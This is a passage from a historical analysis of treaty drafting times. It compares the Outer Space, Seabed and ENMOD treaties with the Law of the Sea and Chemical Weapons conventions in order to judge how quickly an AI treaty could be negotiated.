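# How fast treaties are drafted: superpower-led texts, broad multilateral negotiations and the prospects for an AI treaty

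## The treaties compared and how negotiating time is measured

Governments have written some international treaties in a few months and spent more than a decade on others. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union settled the texts of several arms control treaties largely between themselves, then took them to the United Nations for other states to amend and approve. Three of these superpower-led treaties, on outer space, the seabed and the hostile use of environmental techniques, took between six months and just under two years from first draft to final vote. Broad multilateral negotiations, in which many states draft the text together from the start, have often taken most of a decade or longer. This difference matters for an AI treaty because some developers and forecasters expect AI that can do most skilled human work within a few years. If they are right, a treaty negotiated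 at the slower pace would be finished only after such AI exists.

Five treaties show the contrast:

- The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. Its text took six months, from June to December 1966, by the dates in FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists.
- The Seabed Arms Control Treaty forbids states to place the same weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* puts the first draft in March 1969 and the final vote in December 1970, nearly 21 months later.
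- The Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD, forbids hostile uses of techniques that alter the environment, where the effects are, in the words of FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*, "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Its text took about 16 months, from August 1975 to December 1976.
- The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers territorial waters, straits, fishing, seabed mining and marine pollution in 320 articles and nine annexes. The conference that wrote it first met in December 1973 and voted on it in April 1982, according to Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*.
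- The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these weapons and obliges states to destroy their stocks under inspection. Negotiators worked from an American draft of April 1984, as FAS's *CWC Timeline* records, and the finished text appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), dated that August. That makes a little over eight years.

### The stages of a treaty

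A treaty usually starts as a proposal, a speech or letter in which a government describes a problem and asks others to regulate it. The Law of the Sea Convention goes back to a 1967 speech by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, about deep-seabed minerals. A first complete draft comes later, sometimes years later, when someone writes out the articles in full and formally submits them to the other negotiators (known as "tabling" them).

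When several governments propose rival drafts, negotiators need a single negotiating text, one document that everyone proposes amendments to. Delegations can agree to work from this text without accepting its contents. The chairmen at the Law of the Sea conference issued theirs in May 1975 as the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975). In a covering note, the conference president called it a procedural device and a basis for negotiation, and left every delegation free to submit amendments or new proposals.

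The later stages have settled legal meanings. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of the text. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty by a resolution of a body in which every member state has a vote, such as the UN General Assembly. A conference called to write a treaty adopts it by a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

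States can then sign. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind them, though the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* notes that a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state binds itself by ratifying, and the period between signing and ratifying gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. Entry into force is the date the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it, typically once a fixed number have done so.

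A treaty that is adopted quickly may not bind any state soon, because entry into force can take longer than the drafting. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force less than ten months after the General Assembly approved it, and the Seabed Treaty about seventeen months after. The Law of the Sea Convention could enter into force only twelve months after its sixtieth ratification, and did so in November 1994, twelve and a half years after the vote. Its rules on seabed mining had kept industrialised states from joining, and governments had to negotiate a second agreement to change them.

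### Where the count begins

Drafting time runs from when a government first submits a complete draft to when the final text is adopted. It excludes earlier speeches and studies, and later ratifications.

An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a government proposes Treaty A in January 2000. Another government tables a complete draft in January 2006, the negotiators accept a single text in January 2008, and they adopt the treaty in January 2009. Treaty B is also proposed in January 2000, but its first complete draft comes in January 2001, its single text in January 2005 and its adoption in January 2006.

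| Count starts at | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 9 years | 6 years |
| First complete draft | 3 years | 5 years |
| Single negotiating text | 1 year | 1 year |

Treaty A is slower than the other treaty by the measure in the first row, faster by the second, and equal by the third. Someone could therefore cite a single row to argue either that diplomacy is fast or that it is hopeless.

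Real treaties also leave room to choose the starting date. The Outer Space Treaty took six months counted from the two drafts of June 1966. It took a year counted from 21 December 1965 (the date given in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*), when the General Assembly asked its outer space committee to consider drafting such an agreement. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* adds that the treaty rested largely on a declaration of principles that the Assembly had adopted in 1963, and counting from that declaration gives three years. The total is almost ten years if the count starts in early 1957, when the United States first proposed international checks on the testing of space objects.

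FAS says the seabed treaty took "more than two years of negotiation", but by its own dates the vote came less than 21 months after the first draft. The longer figure presumably includes talks before anyone tabled a draft.

The reasons for measuring drafting time are mostly practical. Its start and end are public events marked by a document or a vote, whereas people can argue indefinitely about who first had the idea for a treaty. Drafting time also covers only the work that a change of procedure could plausibly speed up. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, a study of 88 regional trade agreements, instead measures from the start of talks to their conclusion, so its durations must be adjusted before they can be compared with drafting times.

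A weakness of drafting time, however, is that it ignores whatever negotiators did before a text appeared. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, the two superpowers agreed in July 1974 to hold bilateral discussions and held three rounds before tabling a text for ENMOD. If those talks count, ENMOD took 29 months instead of 16.

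The Law of the Sea Convention hardly fits the definition, because the conference began its substantive work without a basic draft and so there is no government text to count from. The nearest equivalent is the chairmen's text of May 1975, and even that lacked articles on settling disputes, which the president supplied separately. The conference voted on 30 April 1982, a week short of seven years after that text, eight years and almost five months after the first session, and fourteen and a half years after Pardo's speech. Guruswamy, in *Environmental Protection and the United Nations Convention*, counts fifteen years, from the seabed committees to the signing ceremony of December 1982. The UN's own procedural history also uses the day of that ceremony, rather than the day of the vote, as the date of adoption.

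All of these figures are defensible. The seven-year figure is the most comparable to the drafting times of the other treaties, but it leaves out the period when the conference had no text to work from, which was part of why the procedure was slow. A strict count would also make the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiation even longer, because governments had submitted drafts before the American one of 1984.

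The contrast depends heavily on the starting point. The Law of the Sea Convention took about fourteen times as long as the Outer Space Treaty when measured from the first text, but about one and a half times as long when measured from the first proposal. The Seabed Treaty's speed depends less on the starting point, since Malta raised the subject in August 1967 and the Assembly voted three years and four months later. The superpower-led treaties show most clearly that a text can move fast once two governments are ready to write it, but they give much less evidence of how long governments take to become ready.

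### The negotiating bodies

Most of the superpower-led treaties passed through a committee in Geneva. It opened in March 1962 as the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1969, and had American and Soviet co-chairs under both names, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*. In 1978, when it had 31 members, a special session of the General Assembly replaced it with a 40-member Committee on Disarmament with a rotating chair, according to *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It has been called the Conference on Disarmament since 1984. It now has 65 members and works by consensus, so it adopts nothing to which a member formally objects.

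The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space began in 1958, the year after the first satellite launch, as a temporary body of 18 states. The General Assembly made it permanent in 1959, with 24 members. UNOOSA's *COPUOS History* describes the committee's two subcommittees, one scientific and one legal, which first met in 1962. The legal subcommittee examined the American and Soviet drafts of the Outer Space Treaty.

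A plenipotentiary conference is a meeting that governments convene to write a particular treaty. The name comes from "full powers", the document by which a state authorises someone to negotiate or sign for it. The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea was one, and 160 states took part in its eleven sessions.

### Two ways to write a text

The central step in a superpower-led treaty is a private negotiation in which American and Soviet diplomats work out what both can accept, sometimes after each side has tabled its own draft and sometimes before. For the seabed treaty, the two sides tabled rival drafts first. Comments from the Geneva committee, American consultations with NATO allies and private talks between the two delegations then led to a joint draft in October 1969. For the environmental modification treaty, the private talks came first, and each delegation then submitted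 the same text as a separate document at a meeting in August 1975 (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1975).

Other states then propose changes to the text the two governments wrote. These can have a real effect, as with the joint seabed draft, which went through three revisions. For ENMOD, the Geneva committee set up a working group in 1976 to consider, in the words of a United Nations record, "any modifications that any delegation may propose to the identical texts". Delegations did not have to choose between competing drafts or piece one together from fragments.

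The final text goes to the General Assembly, which votes on a resolution approving the treaty or commending it to member states. The vote does not have to be unanimous. The Seabed Treaty passed by 104 votes to 2 with two abstentions, and ENMOD by 96 to 8 with 30 abstentions.

The Outer Space Treaty followed a looser version of the same sequence, starting without a joint draft. The legal subcommittee went through the two rival texts and other members' proposals in fifteen meetings between 12 July and 4 August 1966, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966). The remaining differences went to private consultations during that autumn's Assembly session.

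This procedure does not force the two powers to agree quickly. For the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the private step alone took almost two years. The American and Soviet drafts date from August and September 1965, and the two co-chairmen introduced their new text only on 24 August 1967, according to *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968).

A broad multilateral negotiation has no such pair of drafters. At the Law of the Sea conference, a preparatory committee gave the conference a long list of issues and many competing proposals. The conference divided the subject among three main committees: one for the deep seabed, one for the traditional law of the sea, and one for the marine environment and scientific research. Because 160 delegations cannot draft in one room, much of the bargaining moved into small groups, some official and some set up by the delegations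 themselves. Their work still had to go back to the full bodies.

Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, written just after the 1975 session, describes six weeks of deadlock before delegations asked the three chairmen to write a first text. The chairmen could choose among the existing proposals or draft their own articles, according to a United Nations retrospective (2014). Together with the president, they revised the parts, and in 1977 the conference's leading officers merged them into one document. Seven more groups then took up the hardest issues. The officers would change the text only if a proposal had widespread and substantial support.

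Two rules governed the negotiations. Under the consensus rule, the conference could not vote on a matter of substance until a two-thirds majority had determined that all efforts to reach agreement were exhausted. Under the package deal, no part was settled until every part was, so a state could accept an article it disliked on fishing in return for one it wanted on straits. Treves, a judge of the tribunal the convention created, calls the procedure "at the same time necessary and lengthy". That seems fair for a treaty on so many subjects, although it leaves open whether one treaty had to cover them all. The conference failed to reach consensus on seabed mining and adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

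The Chemical Weapons Convention belongs with the broad negotiations even though it was negotiated in Geneva. By 1984 the superpowers no longer chaired the body there, and the Soviet Union dismissed the American draft at once. The draft still became the basis of a "rolling text", a single document that negotiators kept updating. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, this text showed both what they had agreed and where they still disagreed. The negotiating group also depended on the full Conference on Disarmament to renew its mandate. In January 1992, with the text months from completion, the conference re-established the group for that year's session only.

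## The Outer Space Treaty, 1966

The Outer Space Treaty took 186 days from the first drafts to the final vote. A UN subcommittee agreed on nine of the treaty's seventeen articles, apart from two disputed words, in under four weeks of meetings. It could do so because the General Assembly had already approved much of the wording in 1961 and 1963. The rest of the text took until December, mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about stations for tracking spacecraft.

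### What governments had agreed before 1966

The oldest model for the Outer Space Treaty was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which included both superpowers. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, protects freedom of scientific research, bans new territorial claims and opens every station to inspection. In September 1960 President Eisenhower asked the General Assembly to apply the same principles to outer space and celestial bodies such as the moon and planets.

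For three years the Soviet government would accept limits on military uses of space, FAS recounts, only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short-range and medium-range missiles. It dropped this condition in 1963, after the two powers had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. On 19 September Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the Assembly that his government wanted to ban nuclear weapons in orbit. On 17 October the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. Once Soviet policy had changed, states agreed on the central arms control rule in four weeks. The United States supported the resolution even though it provided for no inspections, because American officials thought their own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

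Governments worked out the more general rules in the same period. Resolution 1721, of December 1961, commended to states the principles that international law applies in space and that space and celestial bodies are free for all to explore and not open to national appropriation. Four governments then submitted five drafts of a longer declaration between September 1962 and April 1963. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 1962, as the Declaration of Legal Principles on 13 December 1963. Its nine paragraphs also covered liability for damage, help for astronauts and ownership of objects in space.

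These resolutions did not bind states as a treaty does. Craig Eisendrath, a State Department official, wrote in a May 1967 article (excerpted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2017) that this mattered most for the Soviet Union, which he considered far more reluctant to break treaties than resolutions.

The legal subcommittee of the UN's outer space committee spent 1964 and 1965 on two narrower agreements, one on rescuing astronauts and returning spacecraft and one on liability. Gaither (1965), in *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*, blamed a lack of progress in 1965 on Soviet unwillingness to reach new agreements with the United States during the Vietnam War. But Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, a clause-by-clause history by two NASA lawyers, report that the 1965 session ended with the rescue agreement almost complete.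 Perhaps the drafting was nearly done but Soviet political consent was missing. At the end of 1965, few people would have predicted a quick treaty. The General Assembly urged the subcommittee to finish the two narrower agreements, and asked it only to consider turning the general principles into a treaty "in the future as appropriate".

### From Johnson's request to the first meeting

Johnson's *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement* (1966) dates the start of progress to 7 May 1966, when he asked Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, to begin consultations on a treaty. Two days later Goldberg wrote to Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who chaired the outer space committee, to request an early meeting of the legal subcommittee. On 11 May Goldberg visited the Soviet ambassador with a written twelve-point outline, which he reproduced in the letter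 accompanying the American text in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966).

The Soviet Union replied on 30 May with a letter from Gromyko proposing a treaty on four principles, all close to Johnson's. Both governments submitted complete drafts on 16 June, less than six weeks after Johnson's request.

The two sides also settled the procedure quickly. The Soviet government had wanted to wait for the General Assembly session that autumn, but on 17 June its diplomats suggested starting even earlier than 12 July, the date the Americans had proposed. Within a week the two sides had agreed to meet on 12 July in Geneva, the city the Soviet side preferred.

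The dates show where the 186 days went:

| Stage | Dates in 1966 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts submitted, meeting arranged | 16 June to 12 July | 26 |
| Subcommittee meets in Geneva | 12 July to 4 August | 23 |
| Recess | 4 August to 12 September | 39 |
| Subcommittee meets in New York | 12 to 16 September | 4 |
| Private talks | 16 September to 8 December | 83 |
| Assembly considers and approves the text | 8 to 19 December | 11 |

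The subcommittee's two sessions account for only 27 of these days, and the private talks for almost half of the total.

### What the subcommittee settled in Geneva

All 28 members of the subcommittee came to Geneva, where the first major question was what the treaty should cover. The American draft dealt only with celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico joined the Soviet Union's allies in preferring the Soviet version. Some delegates argued that several of the proposed articles would hardly work if they applied only on celestial bodies.

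Goldberg accepted the wider scope. In return, the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, offered to consider two American proposals that the Soviet draft lacked, one on reporting space activities and one on access to other countries' stations. They made this trade before anyone had started on the individual articles.

A working group then met from 27 July and accepted nine texts in seven days. These became Articles I to IX. At the closing meeting on 4 August, the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, named the source of each text, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966). Eight came from the 1963 Declaration and the other from resolution 1884.

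Article II, which bars any country from claiming the moon, shows how little drafting remained. The 1961 resolution already ruled out "national appropriation". The 1963 Declaration added that states could not appropriate space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. Both drafts of June 1966 repeated this almost word for word. Delegates debated the article for a few minutes, replaced "and celestial bodies" with "including the moon and other celestial bodies", and made one other small change.

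The first paragraph of Article IV has a similar history. Resolution 1884 had called on states to refrain from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them anywhere else in space. The treaty lists the same three acts, with little change in content, but makes the commitment legally binding, as its parties "undertake not to" commit them.

Most of the agreed wording came from the Soviet draft, which followed the Declaration closely. The American delegation could easily accept this wording because the United States had voted for the Declaration. The American draft had no articles on state responsibility for private space companies or on liability for damage, and Goldberg's delegation accepted the Soviet articles on both with minor corrections.

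The delegates also saved time by leaving some issues for later. They wanted, in a phrase from the debate, "maximum results in a minimum time". The treaty states brief principles on rescue and liability and leaves the details to separate agreements that were already in progress. Both the American and Soviet drafts had an article on settling disputes. The American article sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, while the Soviet one required only consultation. Neither side pressed its version, so the treaty has no such article.

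The treaty's most important omission is a ban on military satellites. The second paragraph of Article IV reserves the moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but not the space around them. Both superpowers already had military satellites in orbit. Dembling and Arons point out that a ban would have brought in disputes that belonged in disarmament talks. Morozov conceded that the question would remain open after the treaty was finished.

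### The disputes that lasted until December

FAS lists the remaining issues as access to facilities, reporting, and the use of military equipment and personnel. This list leaves out the biggest dispute and is slightly wrong about personnel, because the United Nations text of the Geneva articles already allows military personnel to take part in peaceful work on celestial bodies. In Article IV of that text, only "installations" and "and equipment" are in square brackets, which mark disagreement.

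The Soviet delegation wanted to ban military installations as well as bases and fortifications. It also opposed allowing any military equipment, which it thought would create a loophole. The Americans objected that "installations" was vague and that much of the equipment used in space, including the rockets that carried astronauts, had come from military research. Each side eventually gave up one point, so the treaty bans military installations but allows equipment of military origin if its use is peaceful.

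The United States wanted the treaty to require states to report their activities on celestial bodies to the UN Secretary-General and to publish the findings. The Soviet Union wanted reporting to be voluntary, as it was under the 1961 resolution. In New York in September, the American delegation proposed that states report "to the extent feasible and practicable", a phrase from the Antarctic Treaty. This left the two sides only slightly apart, presumably because a government that did not want to report something could usually say that reporting it was not feasible.

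The Antarctic model was harder to apply to station access. The Antarctic Treaty opens all stations to inspectors "at all times", and the American draft used the same words for the moon. Morozov objected that an unannounced visit could endanger astronauts. He wanted visits to be based on reciprocity and held at a time both parties had agreed. Several delegates worried that "reciprocity" might mean only countries with stations of their own could visit other countries' stations, which would leave most of the world with no right of access.

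Goldberg finally accepted the word on the understanding that a state could refuse visitors only from a country that had refused its own visitors. His delegation then dropped "at all times" and proposed that visitors give reasonable advance notice, so that the host could take safety precautions. The subcommittee quickly agreed. Goldberg later told the Senate that the Antarctic rule had not suited a place where people depend on a limited supply of oxygen.

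By mid-September the delegates had nearly settled reporting and access, but the Soviet delegation and its supporters refused to approve any more articles until there was agreement on tracking stations.

Tracking stations follow spacecraft from the ground, and a country needs them in many parts of the world. The United States had built a network of them through agreements with other governments, and the Soviet Union wanted to catch up. The Soviet draft promised "equal conditions" to states engaged in space exploration. Morozov interpreted this as a most-favoured-nation clause, under which a state that let one country build a tracking station would have to give every other party the same opportunity. Few delegates had thought the Soviet Union would put the whole treaty at risk for this, but near the end of the Geneva meetings it became clear that it might.

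The American delegation argued that the clause would put countries that cooperated at a disadvantage. A country that hosted an American station would have to offer the Soviet Union the same, while a country that shared its stations with no one would have no such obligation. Twelve other states, including Brazil, Japan, Mexico and Sweden, shared the objection. When the New York session closed on 16 September, the treaty seemed likely to be delayed indefinitely.

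Some of the states that already hosted American stations joined the two superpowers in the private talks that followed. The talks produced Article X, which keeps the language of equality but little of the obligation. States must "consider on a basis of equality" any request to observe space flights, and the two governments concerned then have to agree on the terms. When Goldberg told the Assembly's political committee that this left every state free to refuse, no one contradicted him. The Soviet Union seems to have gained very little by holding up the treaty for almost three months.

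Goldberg was still reporting unfinished work on 30 November, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, but Johnson announced the agreement on 8 December. More than 35 states, including both superpowers, sponsored the resolution endorsing the treaty, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1966). The Assembly approved the resolution without opposition on 19 December. Sixty states signed the treaty on 27 January 1967. It entered into force on 10 October 1967, after five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had ratified it. The original American draft would have required only two ratifications.

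### What other states asked for

The other members of the subcommittee also changed the superpowers' drafts. Developing countries wanted a binding promise that space exploration would benefit all countries "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". The Soviet draft mentioned this only in its preamble, and the delegates moved it into Article I. Non-aligned and Western states helped widen the treaty's scope and defeat the Soviet tracking clause. Japan, Italy and Mexico each suggested making access to stations depend on the safety of the people inside, which is roughly what the adopted article does.

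Some states got part of what they wanted. Britain, Belgium, Australia and others ran space programmes through international organisations, and asked that those bodies be able to accept the treaty's rights and duties. The Soviet delegation rejected the British proposal because it seemed to put organisations on the same level as states. Article XIII, a weak compromise, applies the treaty to whatever states do through such organisations and leaves the states to sort out the practical problems. India and Australia wanted the text to mention the future agreements on rescue and liability, but got a paragraph in the Assembly's resolution instead.

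Other requests failed:

- India, Austria, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Iran asked for a rule that all of outer space, and not only celestial bodies, be used exclusively for peaceful purposes. Krishna Rao said the treaty would be meaningless without it.
- India wanted states to be "absolutely" liable for damage from their spacecraft, rather than "internationally" liable, a word nobody had explained.
- The United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, proposed that states refrain from broadcasting directly by satellite until international rules existed. It also wanted space powers to help other countries take part in space exploration.
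- Japan asked for a duty to conserve the natural resources of celestial bodies. It withdrew the proposal, suspecting that the space powers feared it would tie their hands.
- Mexico wanted the treaty to say where outer space begins.

The United Nations record suggests that other states could improve the wording and could decide the outcome when the superpowers disagreed. They could not get a rule that both superpowers resisted, above all a limit on military satellites. This probably made the negotiation faster. If India or Mexico had been able to hold out for such a rule, delegates might still have been discussing Article IV a year later. It also meant that the treaty left out what several members considered its main purpose.

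### When the negotiation began

Eisendrath wrote in 1967 that the treaty had been "in progress almost 10 years", which must count from the American proposals of 1957. That is a reasonable measure of how long governments took to regulate weapons in space from the first proposal, but it is misleading as a measure of negotiating speed, because until 1963 the Soviet government either rejected the idea or tied it to American bases.

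According to the Space Studies Institute account, the process took about five years if serious negotiations began in 1962, and could have taken longer if the two superpowers had not pressed for agreement. The five years seem to run until the treaty entered into force in October 1967. The Assembly voted on the treaty a little over four years after the first drafts of the Declaration in September 1962. Counting from 1962 makes sense for measuring how long it took to work out the rules, since governments did most of that work in the Declaration.

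However, the four years include a long interval in which nobody was drafting a general treaty. Work on the Declaration lasted about fifteen months, from September 1962 to December 1963. Almost two and a half years then passed before Johnson's request, and the treaty took seven and a half months after that. Without the interval, the drafting took a little under two years. This is a rough estimate, but probably the best guide to how long two willing superpowers and a UN committee would need to write such a treaty from nothing.

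Of the shorter counts, the seven months from Johnson's request to the announcement of 8 December measure how long it took, once a president asked for a treaty, to write one from principles that governments had already accepted. The six-month drafting time is the figure to compare with other treaties, but it should not be used as a forecast for a subject on which governments have not yet agreed any principles.

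## The Seabed Arms Control Treaty, 1969–1970

The Seabed Treaty took 629 days from first draft to final vote, more than three times as long as the Outer Space Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union spent about seven months agreeing on a joint draft, and getting it through the United Nations took another fourteen. Other states' requests for changes took up some of that time, but a slow Soviet reply and the General Assembly's yearly timetable also account for much of it.

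### How the arms question reached Geneva

Malta's proposal of August 1967 led the General Assembly to set up a committee that December to study how to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes and use its resources in the interests of mankind. The committee put disarmament second to the exploitation of the seabed, according to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (1970). The military question went instead to the Geneva disarmament committee, whose agenda of August 1968 lists it only as an example under "other collateral measures". The question of who owned the minerals stayed with the UN in New York and later passed to the Law of the Sea conference.

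American officials wanted to keep the arms question in Geneva. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written by two National Security Council staff members in April 1969, gave two reasons for submitting an American draft quickly. Doing so would improve the American position in Geneva and keep the UN's seabed committee "from taking over the issue". The Soviet government may have preferred Geneva too. State Department officials thought it valued the chance to negotiate there, away from the political pressures of the General Assembly.

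Negotiators had less agreed wording to start from than they had for outer space. General Assembly resolutions of 1967 and 1968 set the aim of reserving the seabed "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but governments disagreed about what the phrase meant. The Soviet Union and the non-aligned countries understood it as a ban on all military activity, while the United States thought it allowed any military activity that a specific agreement did not forbid.

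### Seven months to a joint draft

The dates of the successive texts show where the time went:

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 1969 | Soviet draft: no military use beyond 12 miles | – |
| 22 May 1969 | American draft: no weapons of mass destruction beyond 3 miles | 65 |
| 19 August 1969 | Soviet offer: no weapons of mass destruction beyond 12 miles | 89 |
| 7 October 1969 | Joint draft | 49 |
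| 30 October 1969 | First revision | 23 |
| 23 April 1970 | Second revision | 175 |
| 1 September 1970 | Third revision | 131 |
| 7 December 1970 | General Assembly vote | 97 |

The Soviet draft would have outlawed the devices on the ocean floor that the United States used to track submarines. Soviet delegates argued that a partial ban would push the arms race towards whatever weapons remained legal. They also thought a total ban would be easier to verify, because there would be no military secrets for inspectors to uncover. The Americans replied that inspectors would then have to decide whether each object on the seabed was military.

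The American government had no draft of its own in March. The National Security Council had met on 12 March without deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which ran the American side of disarmament talks, wanted to submit a text before the Geneva session ended in late May. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed any treaty. They conceded that the United States had no current plan to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, but thought it might need to one day. They also doubted that the country could detect Soviet violations. In case the president overruled them, they set out the terms they would find least harmful. Their paper is attached to a note to the Secretary of Defense by Ware (1969), *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*.

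The Joint Chiefs got most of these terms into the first American draft, but two of them did not last until October:

| Issue | Arms control agency | Joint Chiefs | American draft, May | Joint draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | All nuclear weapons on the seabed | Fixed weapons only | Fixed weapons only | "Fixed" removed |
| Exempt coastal band | 12 miles | 3 miles | 3 miles | 12 miles |
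| Other states' coastal bands | Ban applies | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Checking | Inspection article | No article | Right to observe | Right to verify, without access to installations |

This outcome was predictable. The Joint Chiefs themselves expected the 3-mile limit to be "extremely difficult to negotiate". Keeny and Halperin wrote that none of the four disputes was of overriding importance, and that the United States would almost certainly have to compromise later whatever it proposed. Washington spent much of the spring settling an opening position that it gave up within five months.

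Consulting NATO was quick by comparison. The State Department sent *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) on 13 May, after ten offices had cleared it, including the Joint Chiefs, the Atomic Energy Commission and the White House. The department proposed NATO meetings on 14 and 19 May, with a third on 21 May if necessary, so that the United States could submit its draft on 22 May, the day before the Geneva committee went into recess. It apologised for the hurry and made the question easier for the allies by asking only whether the draft was a suitable basis for negotiation, not whether they would sign it.

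The committee met again on 3 July. On 19 August the Soviet Union offered to drop its call for total demilitarisation and ban only weapons of mass destruction if the United States accepted a 12-mile zone. SIPRI calls the offer unexpected, since most of the committee wanted a wider ban. The Soviet Union said that banning the most dangerous weapons was the fastest way to agreement.

The Defense Department still objected to a 12-mile zone. The United States was willing to accept territorial waters of that width in separate talks on the law of the sea, but only in return for guaranteed passage through straits, and defence officials feared giving away this bargaining point. On 3 September Smith (1969), the director of the arms control agency, argued against them in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*. He said that most allies and most members of the Geneva committee strongly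 preferred 12 miles, and that the zone would apply only to this treaty. Delegates had stayed in Geneva past their planned recess to wait for the American answer, and he warned that if they went home with nothing, the "impatient and excluded majority" at the UN might challenge the committee's role.

The State Department sent NATO governments the reply to the Soviet offer eight days later, with *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969). In the telegram, the department admitted that the government had found it difficult to respond quickly, and asked for NATO's approval by 15 September, four days later.

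Washington spent 79 of the 203 days preparing its two texts before showing them to NATO, 56 in the spring and 23 after the Soviet offer. It planned for NATO to need about nine days in May and four in September, though it also promised to consult the allies again before submitting any joint draft. American documents cannot explain the 89 days before the Soviet offer, but on the American side internal clearance took far longer than consulting NATO.

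The two delegations also saved time by keeping some disputes out of the text. The United States agreed to delete the word "fixed" if the negotiating record showed that a submarine resting on the bottom would not violate the treaty. Its delegate said so when he introduced the joint draft. That October, TIME noted that the status of seas Moscow claimed as its own, including the White Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, remained open.

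### What other states changed

The three concessions most often associated with coastal and smaller states are the 12-mile limit, the disclaimer on maritime claims and the right to ask another country for help with verification. All three were already in the joint draft of 7 October, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969). Other governments had won them earlier, at least in part, by commenting on the two rival drafts. The Americans conceded 12 miles partly because few states supported 3, and added the provision on verification help because several committee members had asked for it.

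Most governments nevertheless found the joint draft inadequate. Canada submitted a paper on verification the day after it appeared, and Sweden proposed an extra article eight days later. The first revision, on 30 October, made four changes:

- It removed the nuclear powers' veto over amendments. In the joint draft, an amendment had needed the approval of a majority of parties and of every party with nuclear weapons.
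- It provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working. The original American draft had included such a conference, but the United States had agreed to drop it in September.
- It gave parties an explicit right to take unresolved doubts to the UN Security Council.
- It closed a gap between territorial waters and the 12-mile line. A country that claimed only 3 miles of sea would have had another 9 miles off its coast where the treaty did not apply, so that a foreign government could have placed weapons there. The revised ban covered this area for everyone except the coastal state.

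These changes took 23 days, although they dealt with some of the most serious objections to the superpowers' control of the treaty. The General Assembly still considered the text unsatisfactory and sent it back to Geneva. Arms and resource issues, which had been kept separate, also began to overlap. The United Nations' *Addendum to the Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (1970) describes extra meetings that the UN's seabed committee held on the draft, at which some delegations asked for more protection of coastal states' rights.

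The April 1970 revision, reproduced in *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, addressed many of these requests. The disclaimer became a separate article that mentioned territorial seas and continental shelves and stated that the treaty did not prejudice any party's position on existing conventions. This presumably mattered to governments that had not accepted the 1958 convention on territorial waters, which the treaty used to define its zone.

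Canada and Italy had complained that only the superpowers had the equipment to inspect the ocean floor. The April text still gave no country a right to American or Soviet help, but it set out a detailed procedure for investigating suspicious objects. The country that found one would first observe it, then consult the country responsible. If doubts remained, the two had to cooperate on further checks, which could include inspection if both agreed, and other countries in the region could take part. If nobody could identify the owner, the finder could inspect the object and had to invite its neighbours to join. All verification had to respect the coastal state's rights to the resources of its continental shelf.

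The third revision added that countries could also verify compliance through the United Nations. It included an article binding them to continue negotiating to prevent an arms race on the seabed, close to what Sweden had proposed ten and a half months earlier, in October 1969. Most of the committee wanted a ban that also covered conventional weapons, but this never became part of the treaty.

### Why this took fourteen months

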